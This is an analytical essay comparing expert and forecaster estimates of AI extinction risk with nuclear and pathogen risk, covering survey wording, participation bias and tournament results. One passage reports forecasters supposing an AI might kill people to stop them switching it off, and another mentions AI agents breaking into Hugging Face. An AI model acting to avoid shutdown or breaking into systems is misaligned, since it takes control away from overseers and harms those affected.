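Those headlines also presented extinction as the definition of an "extremely bad" outcome, while the question mentions it only as an example. A respondent could also count a permanent worldwide dictatorship, or perhaps a war that killed billions, so the chance of extinction alone must be the same or lower.

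In 2023 the mean answer to the question about extinction or disempowerment was 16.2%, well above the 9% for "extremely bad", although one might expect it to be lower because the question does not assume that HLMI exists. This is one sign of how much the wording matters. The rise from 38% in 2023 to 51% in 2024 likewise doesn't show that the worried share grew by a third, because the first figure comes from the five-outcome question and the second from the questions about extinction and disempowerment.

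### What changed between 2016 and 2024

AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) says almost all of its questions were identical to those asked in 2016 and 2022. The respondents differed because each survey invited researchers who had recently published papers.

| Survey | Venues | Respondents | Response rate | Even chance of HLMI by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2 | 352 | 21% | 2061 |
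| 2022 | 2 | 738 | 17% | about 2060 |
| 2023 | 6 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 |
| 2024 | 6 | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 |

In 2016, researchers gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance of arriving within 45 years, and in 2024 they gave it the same chance of arriving within 18 years. But the median chance they gave to an extremely bad outcome was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023.

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the report on the first survey, gives the medians for all five outcomes as 20%, 25%, 20%, 10% and 5%, from best to worst. Each respondent's answers had to add up to 100%, but the medians add up to only 80% because the middle answer for each outcome may come from a different person. The 2016 respondents also judged an argument that AI research done by machines could produce an intelligence explosion. Half gave it no more than a 40% chance of being broadly right, so their 5% median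 for the worst outcome did not come from widespread confidence in that argument.

Although the median did not change, the share of respondents who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance fell from 48% in 2022 to 38% in 2023. If both samples were random, their margins of error would be roughly 4 and 2 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference. The fall is surprising because OpenAI released ChatGPT between the two surveys, experts' expected date for HLMI became 13 years earlier, and famous scientists signed the statement on extinction.

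One possible reason for the drop is that AI Impacts widened its invitations from two conferences to six venues in 2023. Suppose half of the 2023 respondents came from the original two conferences, and 48% of them still gave such an outcome at least a 10% chance. If only 28% of the other half did, the overall figure would fall to 38%. Researchers may also have found advanced AI less mysterious after using ChatGPT for a year. The published shares don't show whether researchers changed their minds or the survey reached different researchers.

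In 2019 the political scientist Baobao Zhang, who had co-written the report on the 2016 survey, and her colleagues asked machine-learning researchers about the long-run effects of human-level machine intelligence. The median probability of an extremely bad outcome was 2%, compared with 5% in the other surveys. Zhang's team defined human-level machine intelligence somewhat less strictly than AI Impacts does, as machines that can do every or almost every task people do now. Respondents who imagined a weaker system might reasonably fear it less. The gap between 2% and 5% may also exaggerate the difference in opinion, since people choose both round numbers to mean "small, but not zero".

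Yet the same researchers strongly favoured work on safety. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), which reports other answers from Zhang's survey, found that 68% wanted the field to give AI safety a higher priority, compared with 47% in AI Impacts' 2016 survey. By December 2024, 72% of AI Impacts' respondents wanted more safety research. But Zhang's 2019 questionnaire described safety as making systems more robust, more trustworthy and better at doing what their operators intend, which researchers might want even if they had never considered extinction. Support for safety research is therefore a poor guide to how likely they think extinction is, though it suggests that those who gave low probabilities were not simply indifferent to safety.

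### Do worried researchers answer more often?

About nine in ten people invited in 2024 did not reply. As with the NLP survey, this biases the results only if people's opinions about AI's dangers affected whether they replied.

To try to avoid attracting mainly researchers with strong opinions, such as a fear of extinction, AI Impacts left the content and aims of its first survey out of the invitation. In 2023 the organisers also offered each participant $50, which gives people without strong opinions a reason to answer.

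After the 2016 survey, Grace and her co-authors also tested for bias by using public information to compare their respondents with a random sample of 399 people who had not responded. The two groups differed little in seniority, gender, country of origin or how often other researchers cited their work. This makes some kinds of bias unlikely. For example, if senior professors had been both less worried and much less willing to answer, they would have been underrepresented among the respondents.

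The test could not detect differences in opinion between people with the same measured characteristics. Of two equally senior and equally cited professors in the same country, the one more worried about AI may be more willing to spend time on a survey about its future. The 2016 report acknowledges that unmeasured characteristics could still have biased the results. The test also examined only the 2016 sample. By 2024 the response rate had halved, and the survey was so well known that some later invitees must have guessed what it would ask. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace recalls that the report on the first survey was the 16th most discussed paper in the world in 2017.

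A calculation shows how strong such a bias would have to be. Suppose that researchers who give at least 10% to the worst outcomes are k times as likely to answer as everyone else. If r is their share among respondents, their true share of the people invited is

r / (r + k(1 − r)).

The table applies this to the 38% from 2023 and the 51% from 2024, which answer different questions.

| How much likelier worried researchers are to answer (k) | True share, if 38% of respondents are worried | True share, if 51% are |
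|---|---|---|
| Half as likely | 55% | 68% |
| Equally likely | 38% | 51% |
| Twice as likely | 23% | 34% |
| Three times as likely | 17% | 26% |
| Five times as likely | 11% | 17% |

Worried researchers could easily have been twice as likely as others to answer the survey. In that case, 23% of those invited in 2023 would have given an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance, which is still a substantial minority. It is much harder to believe that worried researchers were five times as likely to answer. With an overall response rate of 15%, about one in ten of the other researchers would have had to answer and about half of the worried ones, a rate that unsolicited emails to busy people rarely get. Participation bias may well have inflated the figures, but it could hardly have produced them if almost nobody in the field was worried.

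The response rate fell by a third between 2023 and 2024, which makes it harder to interpret the rise in the median estimate for extinction or disempowerment from 5% to 10%. Researchers may have grown more concerned, or less worried researchers may have lost interest in the survey. The mean rose by only about two points, so even a small change in who answered could explain that increase.

Bias could also run the other way. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that surveys of AI researchers may include too many people who are optimistic about what the field can achieve, since people who expect little from a field tend not to enter it. This could make HLMI seem closer than it is. The effect on the extinction figures is less clear, because someone who expects powerful machines may find them more promising or more frightening. The review adds that AI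 researchers have no track record of predicting AGI, so even a representative sample's forecasts might be wrong.

Portfolio reports that AI Impacts thinks its survey probably underrepresents staff at the leading AI companies, because those companies publish less and less at the venues from which it draws its invitees. These staff see new systems first, and some of them are very worried. SMARTmania's Czech report *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* describes interviews that the non-profit Palisade Research published with twelve current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked for the first two, put the chance of human extinction at about one half. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at no less than 10%, which he called absurdly high.

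But the interviews cannot fill this gap. Palisade approached people through its own contacts, and it acknowledges that people with something to say were most likely to accept and that safety teams are overrepresented. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind told viewers to be suspicious of her too, because an AI lab pays her. A representative sample of company staff might raise AI Impacts' median or leave it unchanged.

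Other critics object to the questions more than to the sample. The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich thinks many of them are written from the viewpoint of people who already fear extinction. Some critics also distrust the survey's funders.

### Answers from before the agents

All the answers in the AI Impacts series predate the AI systems and incidents of 2025 and 2026. The latest survey was published in September 2026, but its last respondents replied in December 2024, about nineteen months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Ordinary use of AI has also changed a lot since then, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). In 2026 some companies began to let agents do market research, contact suppliers and negotiate contracts, and scientists have used AI to help design new viruses.

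Some of the same people would surely be more worried now, but it isn't safe to assume that the group as a whole would be. The share who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance was lower in 2023, after a year of rapid progress and public alarm. Researchers who agree with LeCun that the break-ins were mainly engineering failures would have little reason to change their answers.

One small poll was taken after the incidents. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian report, says that the website Cybernews questioned 103 AI researchers between 1 and 9 October 2026. Of these, 9.7% (ten people) expected AI's long-term effect on humanity to be extremely negative, 19.4% expected it to be somewhat negative, and 48.5% expected it to be good. Cybernews counted the people who expect an extremely negative effect, whereas AI Impacts averaged the probabilities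 that people gave to one, so the 9.7% is not comparable with AI Impacts' mean of 9% from 2023. Somebody who expects AI to turn out well but sees a 10% chance of extinction would be counted in Cybernews's 48.5%.

The company researchers who made headlines in September 2026 also made a stronger claim than the typical survey respondent. Evan Hubinger put the chance of all humans dying within a decade at over 10%. The median answer in AI Impacts' survey was 10%, but the question also covered disempowerment and had no deadline, so a respondent could give that answer while thinking it very unlikely that AI will kill everyone by 2036.

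No question in the series compares the danger of AI with that of a weapon. The closest one asks how much concern is warranted about AI helping dangerous groups obtain tools such as engineered viruses. The surveys also do not ask how likely nuclear war is or how likely it would be to end humanity, so the answers cannot show whether respondents consider AI or nuclear war the greater danger. To find out, someone would have to ask the same people about both dangers in the same terms, as forecasting tournaments have done with other participants.

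## How do forecasters rank AI against nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens?

Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), a non-profit that studies how well people predict events, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Its 169 participants estimated how likely AI, nuclear weapons and disease each were to kill a tenth of humanity or nearly everyone. The organisers also wanted to know whether participants who disagreed could persuade one another.

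### Who took part and what they did

Eighty-nine of the participants were superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions in forecasting tournaments, usually without special knowledge of the subject. They earned that record mostly on political and economic questions with short deadlines. The other 80 were experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biological risks or existential risk in general. FRI recruited them by advertising and by approaching university departments, laboratories and organisations that work on existential risk.

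The experts were not a representative sample of their professions. Of the 14 biological-risk experts, eight were graduate students, according to Williams, in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* About 42% of all the experts had attended a meetup of effective altruism, a movement in which worry about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. (A reader quotes these figures from the tournament's report beneath the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*.)

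The tournament had four stages. Participants first made forecasts alone and wrote down their reasons. FRI then put them into teams, which discussed the questions in online comment threads and agreed on team forecasts. Each team also wrote a document giving the best argument for its median, the reasons for a higher or lower forecast, and the points still in dispute. Participants could revise their own forecasts until 31 October, and the published medians come from the final stage.

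FRI had participants answer questions about the worst pandemics without discussion, in surveys before and after the tournament, because it feared that a written debate about how a pathogen might kill a tenth of humanity could help somebody make one.

The tournament defined a catastrophe as an event that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, or about 800 million people today. This threshold is high even for nuclear war. In the 2022 famine modelling, the explosions in the largest war kill 360 million people, so that war would count as a catastrophe only if hunger killed hundreds of millions more. The tournament's definition of extinction included any fall in the world's population to below 5,000, but not permanent disempowerment, which AI Impacts' question covers.

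### Rewarding forecasts that nobody can check

Forecasting tournaments normally reward people whose predictions come true. They can't do this for forecasts about 2100, and no one would survive to be rewarded for correctly predicting extinction. *Improving judgments of existential risk* (Tetlock, 2022) proposes reciprocal scoring, which tests how well forecasters predict one another's judgments.

For all questions with deadlines after 2030, FRI scored participants on how well they guessed the median forecasts of superforecasters and experts. For example, a participant might forecast a 5% chance that AI will cause extinction by 2100, and guess that the superforecasters' median will be 1% and the experts' 4%. The organisers can score both guesses as soon as the tournament ends, but they cannot yet score the 5% forecast. The NLP survey had asked similar questions to find out whether researchers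 knew their colleagues' views, but in the tournament good guesses could earn money. FRI also gave prizes for persuasive explanations.

Reciprocal scoring relies on a careful group's median being close to the truth, so that participants can best predict it by working out the right answer. But they can also predict it by knowing the group's members. Superforecasters scored higher than experts overall, and Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with FRI, attributes their lead to better predictions of other superforecasters' forecasts. The two groups predicted experts' forecasts about equally well. Superforecasters are a small community and often discuss forecasts together, so familiarity may explain their advantage.

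The forecasters with the best reciprocal scores also gave lower estimates of the risk from AI. The top fifth of AI experts by this measure put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.24%, compared with 3% for AI experts as a whole. The top fifth of superforecasters put it at 0.088%, compared with 0.38% for all superforecasters. Good reciprocal scores go with accuracy on short-range questions, which is a reason to take the lower figures seriously. But the top fifth of AI experts was only five people, and nobody knows whether good scores also go with accuracy on forecasts decades ahead.

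### Nuclear weapons lead for catastrophe, AI for extinction

The table gives the median forecasts for the period to 2100. "Specialists" are AI experts for AI, nuclear experts for nuclear weapons and biological-risk experts for pathogens.

| Danger | Catastrophe: superforecasters | Catastrophe: specialists | Extinction: superforecasters | Extinction: specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.13% | 12% | 0.38% | 3% |
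| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 8% | 0.074% | 0.55% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 3% | 0.01% | 1% |

Superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were almost twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity, but that AI was about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction. Hadshar's summary that they consider AI "half as dangerous as nuclear weapons" is therefore true only of the risk of killing a tenth of humanity.

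The order changes because superforecasters expected very few nuclear catastrophes to kill everyone. Dividing their extinction median by their catastrophe median gives about one in 54 for nuclear weapons and one in six for AI, though these ratios are rough because the two medians may come from different people. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk?*, forecasters pointed out that a war between great powers would mostly strike the Northern Hemisphere and that people on remote Pacific islands or the Arctic tundra would be unlikely targets. Some similarly argued that AI would have little to gain from hunting down remote communities. Others thought an AI system might have a reason to kill people, such as to stop them from switching it off.

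The specialists' medians put AI first at both thresholds, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because each median comes from a different group. In the final survey, about 30 AI experts judged AI, 13 nuclear experts judged nuclear weapons and seven biological-risk experts judged pathogens. If experts in every field exaggerate the danger of their own subject, and AI experts do so most, AI could come first even if it were not the greatest danger.

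Experts in other fields also considered AI more likely than nuclear weapons to cause extinction, so this ranking does not depend on AI experts' opinion of their own field. The nuclear and biological-risk experts gave a median of 2% for extinction from AI, above the nuclear experts' 0.55% for nuclear weapons and the biological-risk experts' 1% for engineered pathogens. The general existential-risk experts put extinction from AI at 4.75%, almost seven times their 0.7% for nuclear weapons, but they may have chosen their careers partly because they feared AI.

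The deadline affects the ranking too. The next table compares the median chances of catastrophe by three dates.

| By the end of | AI: superforecasters | Nuclear: superforecasters | AI: AI experts | Nuclear: nuclear experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.01% | 0.5% | 0.35% | 1% |
| 2050 | 0.73% | 1.83% | 5% | 3.4% |
| 2100 | 2.13% | 4% | 12% | 8% |

For the period to 2030, superforecasters considered a nuclear catastrophe fifty times as likely as one from AI, and the specialists' median forecasts were also highest for nuclear weapons. The specialists' figure for AI overtakes their figure for nuclear weapons by 2050, but the superforecasters' never does. Even for extinction, superforecasters considered nuclear weapons the more likely cause up to 2030, at 0.001% against 0.0001% for AI. Someone in 2022 could therefore consistently consider AI the greater danger over the century while ranking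 nuclear weapons above it for the decade.

Engineered pathogens usually came last. Superforecasters thought a natural disease slightly more likely than an engineered one to kill a tenth of humanity (1% against 0.8%), though they thought an engineered one more likely to cause extinction. Among the specialists' medians for extinction, the biological-risk experts' 1% is higher than the nuclear experts' 0.55%, which does not fit Williams's statement that every group put biological risks last of the three. The 1% is the median of seven people's answers, so one or two different answers might have reversed the order.

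Biological-risk experts and superforecasters also differed by a factor of 100 in their estimates of extinction risk from engineered pathogens, compared with about eight for AI and seven for nuclear weapons. In percentage points, the largest disagreement was over AI, which is usually described as the tournament's main disagreement. Williams suggests that some biological-risk experts may have been thinking of a pathogen released by an AI system. Such an attack could belong in either the AI row or the engineered-pathogen row of the first table, so the two rows are less separate than they appear.

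### How forecasters reached such numbers

Forecasters usually start from a base rate, how often similar events have happened before. By 2022 the world had gone 77 years without a nuclear catastrophe as the tournament defined it, so most forecasters took the base rate to be zero. Others counted every hostile use of a nuclear weapon, which gave one or two cases depending on whether they treated Hiroshima and Nagasaki as separate events. One team noted that the choice of base rate could change an estimate by a factor of ten or more.

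Some forecasters who started from zero used the "rule of three", which says that if an event hasn't happened in n years, its annual risk is probably no higher than 3 divided by n. For nuclear catastrophe, 77 years without one gives a limit of 3 ÷ 77, or 3.9% a year. The superforecasters' estimate of 4% by 2100 works out at about 0.05% a year, far below that limit. Forecasters who raised their estimates from zero often cited near misses such as the Cuban missile crisis. The sceptics tended to doubt the models of nuclear winter.

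AI had no comparable history, so estimates of its risk depended heavily on when forecasters expected AGI to arrive. After the tournament, FRI asked participants to assume that AGI would exist by 2070. FRI defined AGI as cheap AI systems that can fully replace human labour, or an equally profound transformation.

| Chance of extinction | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| From AI by 2100, no assumption about AGI | 0.225% | 2% |
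| By 2100, if AGI exists by 2070 | 1% | 6% |
| By 2200, if AGI exists by 2070 | 3% | 7% |

(The first row differs from the tournament's main figures because only some participants answered the survey.)

When asked to assume AGI, superforecasters more than quadrupled their estimate, but it was still a sixth of the AI experts' estimate. With the deadline moved to 2200, the AI experts' estimate was little more than twice the superforecasters'. Much of the disagreement therefore seems to be about how soon after AGI extinction might happen. The comparison with the first row is approximate because the two later questions covered human extinction without specifying a cause, and did not count a fall in population below 5,000 as extinction.

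Participants did not set priorities by probability alone. When FRI asked how they would divide an extra $10,000 or the time of 100 new researchers among the dangers, both groups gave AI the largest share. FRI also asked how they would divide $50 billion in a world that spent nothing on preventing catastrophes, and in the survey after the tournament, superforecasters gave the largest share to nuclear risk and the second largest to AI. Hadshar suggests that they thought nuclear risk deserved more money in total but that AI was more underfunded.

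### Four months of debate

According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the plan was to reach agreement by combining superforecasters' skill with experts' knowledge. *Forecasting existential risks* (Karger, 2023) reports only "minimal convergence" after participants had exchanged millions of words and thousands of forecasts. Few people changed their minds, even among the most active, although they could earn money by persuading others.

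Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) write in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that this would be puzzling if participants had weighed each new argument impartially. They think it more likely that people looked for evidence to support what they already believed, especially about dates so distant that they wouldn't face embarrassment for being wrong. The participants who believed most strongly in AI risk made extreme forecasts for the long term but not the short term, and overestimated how worried other participants were about the long term.

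The format probably contributed too. One participant commented on FRI's announcement that he had waited more than a week for replies and by then had forgotten his own reasoning. Another had wanted calls in which people could examine each other's assumptions. According to another comment, 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. These problems make the tournament a weaker test of whether debate can change minds, but they cannot explain why the two groups initially disagreed. FRI later paired worried and sceptical forecasters to study that question.

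Superforecasters' median estimate of the risk of extinction from engineered pathogens fell by a factor of ten between the surveys before and after the tournament, while the biological-risk experts' median rose slightly. Participants had not formally debated this question.

### How the short-term predictions turned out

By mid-2025, the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares those answers with the 2022 forecasts. Both groups had badly underestimated AI progress. The table shows the probability each group had given to the actual results on four tests.

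| Test | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The AI experts did better on all four, but they also gave each result less than a 50% chance. Both groups expected a higher risk of extinction if AGI came by 2070, so forecasters who now expect AGI sooner than they did then would, by their own reasoning, have grounds to raise their risk estimates. How much they would raise them is unclear, because test scores don't measure whether a system would harm anyone.

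Experts may also have a better record on AI partly because they tend to expect fast progress in their own subject. The same tendency made climate experts less accurate than superforecasters on climate technology. Climate experts predicted that machines would remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 and superforecasters predicted 0.32 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million.

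The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions. Both easily beat a sample of educated members of the public. Individual forecasters, however, did not beat a simple formula that predicted no change, partly because many questions concerned rare events that did not occur. Participants' short-term accuracy had almost no correlation with how worried they were about extinction, so the results give little reason to prefer either group's ranking of AI and nuclear weapons.

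More of the forecasts can be checked in 2030, including one on whether Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and AI experts 9%.

### Toby Ord's estimates

In *The Precipice* (2020), published before the tournament, Toby Ord estimated the chance that each of these dangers would cause an existential catastrophe over roughly the next hundred years. His is the best-known attempt by one scholar to put them all on a single scale. Hadshar presents Ord's estimates alongside the tournament's.

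| Danger | Ord: existential catastrophe by 2120 | Superforecasters: extinction by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 10% | 0.38% |
| Engineered pathogens | 3.3% | 0.01% |
| Nuclear weapons | 0.1% | 0.074% |
| All causes | 16.67% (one in six) | 1% |

Ord estimates that the risk from AI is a hundred times the risk from nuclear weapons, while the superforecasters estimate that it is five times as high. Ord also put engineered pathogens far above nuclear weapons, while the superforecasters put them below. They therefore disagree about the ratio of AI risk to nuclear risk, although Hadshar writes that they agree on the ratios between the risks.

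The estimates differ partly because Ord also counted permanent disempowerment, which AI could cause without killing anyone, and because his deadline was twenty years later. Both differences should have made his nuclear figure larger too, yet the superforecasters' figure is close to his. They evidently thought literal extinction through nuclear war more likely than he did, and the tournament's nuclear experts, at 0.55%, thought it more likely still.

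Ord's figures are one person's considered judgment, and he warned that each could easily be three times too high or too low. If his estimate for AI were three times too high and his estimate for nuclear weapons three times too low, the corrected figure for AI would still be more than ten times the one for nuclear weapons.

### Forecasts since the tournament

Nobody seems to have repeated the tournament's full comparison, but newer studies cover parts of it. In Open Nuclear Network's *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, 110 experts and 41 superforecasters estimated the chance that nuclear weapons would kill at least 10 million people by 2045. The experts' median estimate was 5%, and the superforecasters' was 1%.

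The superforecasters' 1% is hard to reconcile with the tournament, where superforecasters gave a 1.83% chance by 2050 to a nuclear catastrophe at least 80 times as deadly. Spread evenly over the years, that would be about 1.5% by 2045, still more than the 1% for the smaller disaster. The two sets of forecasts came from different groups at different times, and some tournament teams argued that the war in Ukraine made 2022 unusually dangerous. But if the same kind of forecaster can give a higher probability to a much worse event, the tournament's twofold gap between AI and nuclear catastrophe is not a secure basis for ranking them.

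The Institute for Security and Technology's survey on AI used the same threshold as the survey in which experts gave nuclear weapons a 5% chance. Only 40% of its respondents gave AI at least a 5% chance by 2050, so their median was below 5%. Experts may therefore still have considered nuclear weapons the more likely cause of disasters of this smaller size, although the two surveys questioned different people.

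FRI's newest source of forecasts is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which it launched in June 2025 and plans to run for three years. Every month, FRI surveys 60 superforecasters, 1,400 members of the public and more than 300 experts, including computer scientists, economists, AI company staff and policy researchers. Participants explain their answers, so FRI can later check both the forecasts and the reasoning.

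LEAP's first three rounds were about AI's progress, its use in science and its adoption by society. FRI tends to study risk in separate projects, though it plans some risk questions for the panel, so these rounds offer no new ranking of AI and weapons. The nearest result concerns how much AI will change the world, not how much harm it might do. The median expert expected its effect by 2040 to resemble that of a "technology of the century", such as electricity or the car, and experts gave a 32% chance that it would at least match a "technology of the millennium", such as the printing press. (They also predicted that 23% of the panel would describe progress by 2030 as "rapid", which FRI at first misreported as the probability of rapid progress.)

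LEAP's superforecasters mostly agreed with its experts, but where they differed, the experts usually expected faster progress. In 2022, AI experts were much more likely than superforecasters to predict rapid progress. If the two groups now hold similar views about progress, any remaining gap in how much they fear AI would have to come mostly from different views about what powerful AI would do. However, LEAP's panelists are not the same people as the 2022 forecasters, and its early rounds did not measure how much the panelists feared AI.

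In a separate Forecasting Research Institute study, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the median expert in biology or biosecurity put the annual risk of a major human-caused epidemic at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if language models gained certain capabilities. On those figures, four fifths of the higher risk would exist only because of AI. A forecaster ranking AI against engineered pathogens would have to decide whether to attribute that share to AI or to pathogens.

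## How far does the answer depend on how the question is worded?

Forecasters have to guess whether an AI-designed pathogen belongs under AI or under disease unless the question specifies which. Researchers have measured how much such details affect answers, usually by giving different versions of a question to random groups. If the versions differ only in presentation and not in substance, a difference in the answers is called a framing effect. Some rewordings have moved results by a few percentage points, but in one experiment, a new answer scale and a few examples lowered the public's estimate of the risk from AI by a factor of 600,000.

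### Naming a worry and estimating a risk

University College London (UCL) surveyed 4,260 AI researchers in the summer of 2024, according to Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society*. The survey asked "What worries you most about AI?", and respondents answered in their own words. Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes how she and her colleagues sorted 3,718 of the answers into topics by hand. The table lists some of these topics.

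| Topic | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse (incorrect or inappropriate use) | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Jobs | 7.1% |
| Keeping AI under control and in line with human values | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Superintelligent or sentient AI | 2.0% |
| Disempowerment of humans | 1.0% |

Karanam calls the results "a clear corrective to the media hype" about existential risk. They do show that extinction is not the first thing most researchers think of. But the 3.4% leaves out related worries that she counted separately, such as control and disempowerment. The last four rows add up to 10.4%, though the share of answers raising any of these worries may be lower because some answers fell under more than one topic (the shares in her full list add up to about 137%).

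The 3.4% is also compatible with a typical extinction estimate of 5% or 10%, because people can worry more about a lesser harm that they think is almost certain. All 3,718 people could have given extinction a 5% chance without any of them mentioning it. AI Impacts' 2023 survey suggests that this combination is common. Of the respondents who rated a list of possible developments, 86% thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern. In the same survey, 58% gave an outcome as bad as extinction at least a 5% chance.

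UCL's own results show how much an open question can leave out. Tech Brew reports that 77% of the researchers cited misinformation and fake news as a concern, almost nine times the share who mentioned it unprompted. Respondents could evidently choose several concerns, since the others Tech Brew lists have shares of 65%, 59% and 47%. People choosing from a list pick every concern they recognize, whereas people answering an open question write down the one or two that come to mind. If a list had raised the figure for existential risk by the same factor, it would have been about 30%, though the factor might have been different.

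Short answers in people's own words are also hard to interpret. Karanam notes that few of the researchers who worried about misuse described a specific case. Someone who wrote only "bad actors" might have been thinking of email fraud or of an engineered plague, and only the plague is comparable with a nuclear weapon.

Rethink Priorities (2024) used an open-ended question, asking 1,452 adults in Britain to list the three things most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years. It concluded that AI was much less of a concern than nuclear weapons or the climate. This is close to a direct comparison of AI with a weapon, but the respondents were not experts, and they listed dangers without saying how likely each one was. Nuclear war may also come to mind first simply because it has been familiar for decades.

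### Three versions of the extinction question

In 2023 AI Impacts randomly assigned each respondent one of three versions of its question about extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment".

| What respondents gave a probability for | Answers | Median | Mean | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause it | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems causes it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
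| Future AI advances cause it within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

(Grace and colleagues describe the last column in one place as the share who gave "greater than 10%", but they must mean at least 10%. If 51% had given more than 10% to the second version, its median would also be above 10%.)

The third version has a deadline, so it should get lower answers than the first, and it did. The second should too, because it covers only loss of control of AI, and AI advances could also end humanity in other ways, such as people using AI to kill everyone on purpose. Yet its mean was 3.2 points higher than the first version's. With samples of this size, chance would produce so large a gap less than 1% of the time, and the 2022 survey had found the same order with far fewer people. Each respondent saw only one version, so no individual was inconsistent. Psychologists have found on other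 topics that people often judge an event more likely when its description includes a cause, perhaps because they can picture it more easily, and that may have happened here.

Mentioning control raised the median from 5% to 10%. The median for the first version rose by the same amount between the 2023 and 2024 surveys, so a reader who compared the second version from one year with the first version from another could easily mistake a difference in wording for a change of mind.

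All three averages are also well above the 9% probability that respondents gave to the worst of five possible long-run effects of HLMI. This may be because people tend to give some probability to every option in a list, which leaves less for the worst option when the other four are not disasters. AI Impacts did not test this explanation.

Adding an example to one question made no detectable difference to the answers in AI Impacts' 2023 survey. AI Impacts asked how much priority society should give to AI safety research, and showed half of the respondents an extra example of such research, about bias in AI models.

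### Years or probabilities, tasks or jobs

AI Impacts found much larger effects when it asked about dates. It asked a random half of the respondents how many years it would take for HLMI to have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. It asked the other half how likely HLMI was to be feasible within 10, 20 and 40 years. Both groups were estimating how the chance of HLMI grows over time, but the first group's answers put the 50% point 17 years away, in 2040, and the second group's put it 34 years away, in 2057. The published date of 2047 combines the two. People who were given fixed periods also gave later dates in the 2016 and 2022 surveys.

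AI Impacts also asked some respondents about the "full automation of labor", which it defined as the point when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Occupations are made up of tasks, so HLMI, which covers every task, should be able to do every job. Yet respondents gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving by 2047 and full automation a 50% chance only by 2116. The gap between the two dates has been more than 60 years in every survey that Grace and colleagues compare.

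They do not know why, but they point to two differences besides the definitions. Only the HLMI question included an instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption. And before the question on full automation, respondents had to consider four occupations, including surgeon and AI researcher, and then think of a job that machines would be among the last to take over. Thinking about such a job probably leads people to give a later date for automating all jobs.

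Grace and colleagues acknowledge that if seemingly unimportant changes in wording can move answers this far, even the average answer to a question may be a poor guide to the truth. There is no obvious reason why the same people's estimates of extinction risk should be more stable, since extinction is harder to picture than a machine doing a job. A difference between 5% and 10% is therefore too small to rely on heavily if the two figures come from differently worded questions.

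When a respondent expects advanced AI to arrive also affects their estimate of any risk with a deadline. Suppose a researcher thinks machines able to do all human work would have a 10% chance of causing extinction by 2100 if anyone built them before then, and no chance otherwise. If she sees an even chance of such machines by 2047, the chance by 2100 is at least even, so her overall risk is at least 5%. If she puts the even chance at 2116 instead, her overall risk is at most 5%.

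Changes in the estimates over time are more reliable than the estimates themselves, as long as the wording of the question stays the same. Between 2022 and 2023, the expected date moved 13 years earlier for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and 48 years earlier for full automation. Even the later of the two HLMI answers from 2023, at 34 years, was sooner than the combined 2022 figure of 37 years.

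### From 2% to one in 30 million

The largest effect appears in two surveys by FRI. The first put some of its tournament's questions to 912 American college graduates, who answered in percentages. They gave a median chance of 5% that humanity would be extinct by 2100 and 2% that AI would be the cause. In the follow-up, FRI asked the same group to answer in the form "1 in X", after showing them ten examples, such as the chance of a coin landing tails (1 in 2), of dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) and of a newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million).

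| Median chance by 2100 | In percentages | As "1 in X", after examples |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction from any cause | 5% (1 in 20) | 1 in 15 million |
| Extinction caused by AI | 2% (1 in 50) | 1 in 30 million |

Neither column is a reliable measure of what these people believe. On a percentage scale, someone who thinks extinction very unlikely may write 1% or 2% because those are the smallest numbers in everyday use. After reading the examples, the same person may decide that extinction is less likely than a baby becoming president and write longer odds than the ones listed for that example.

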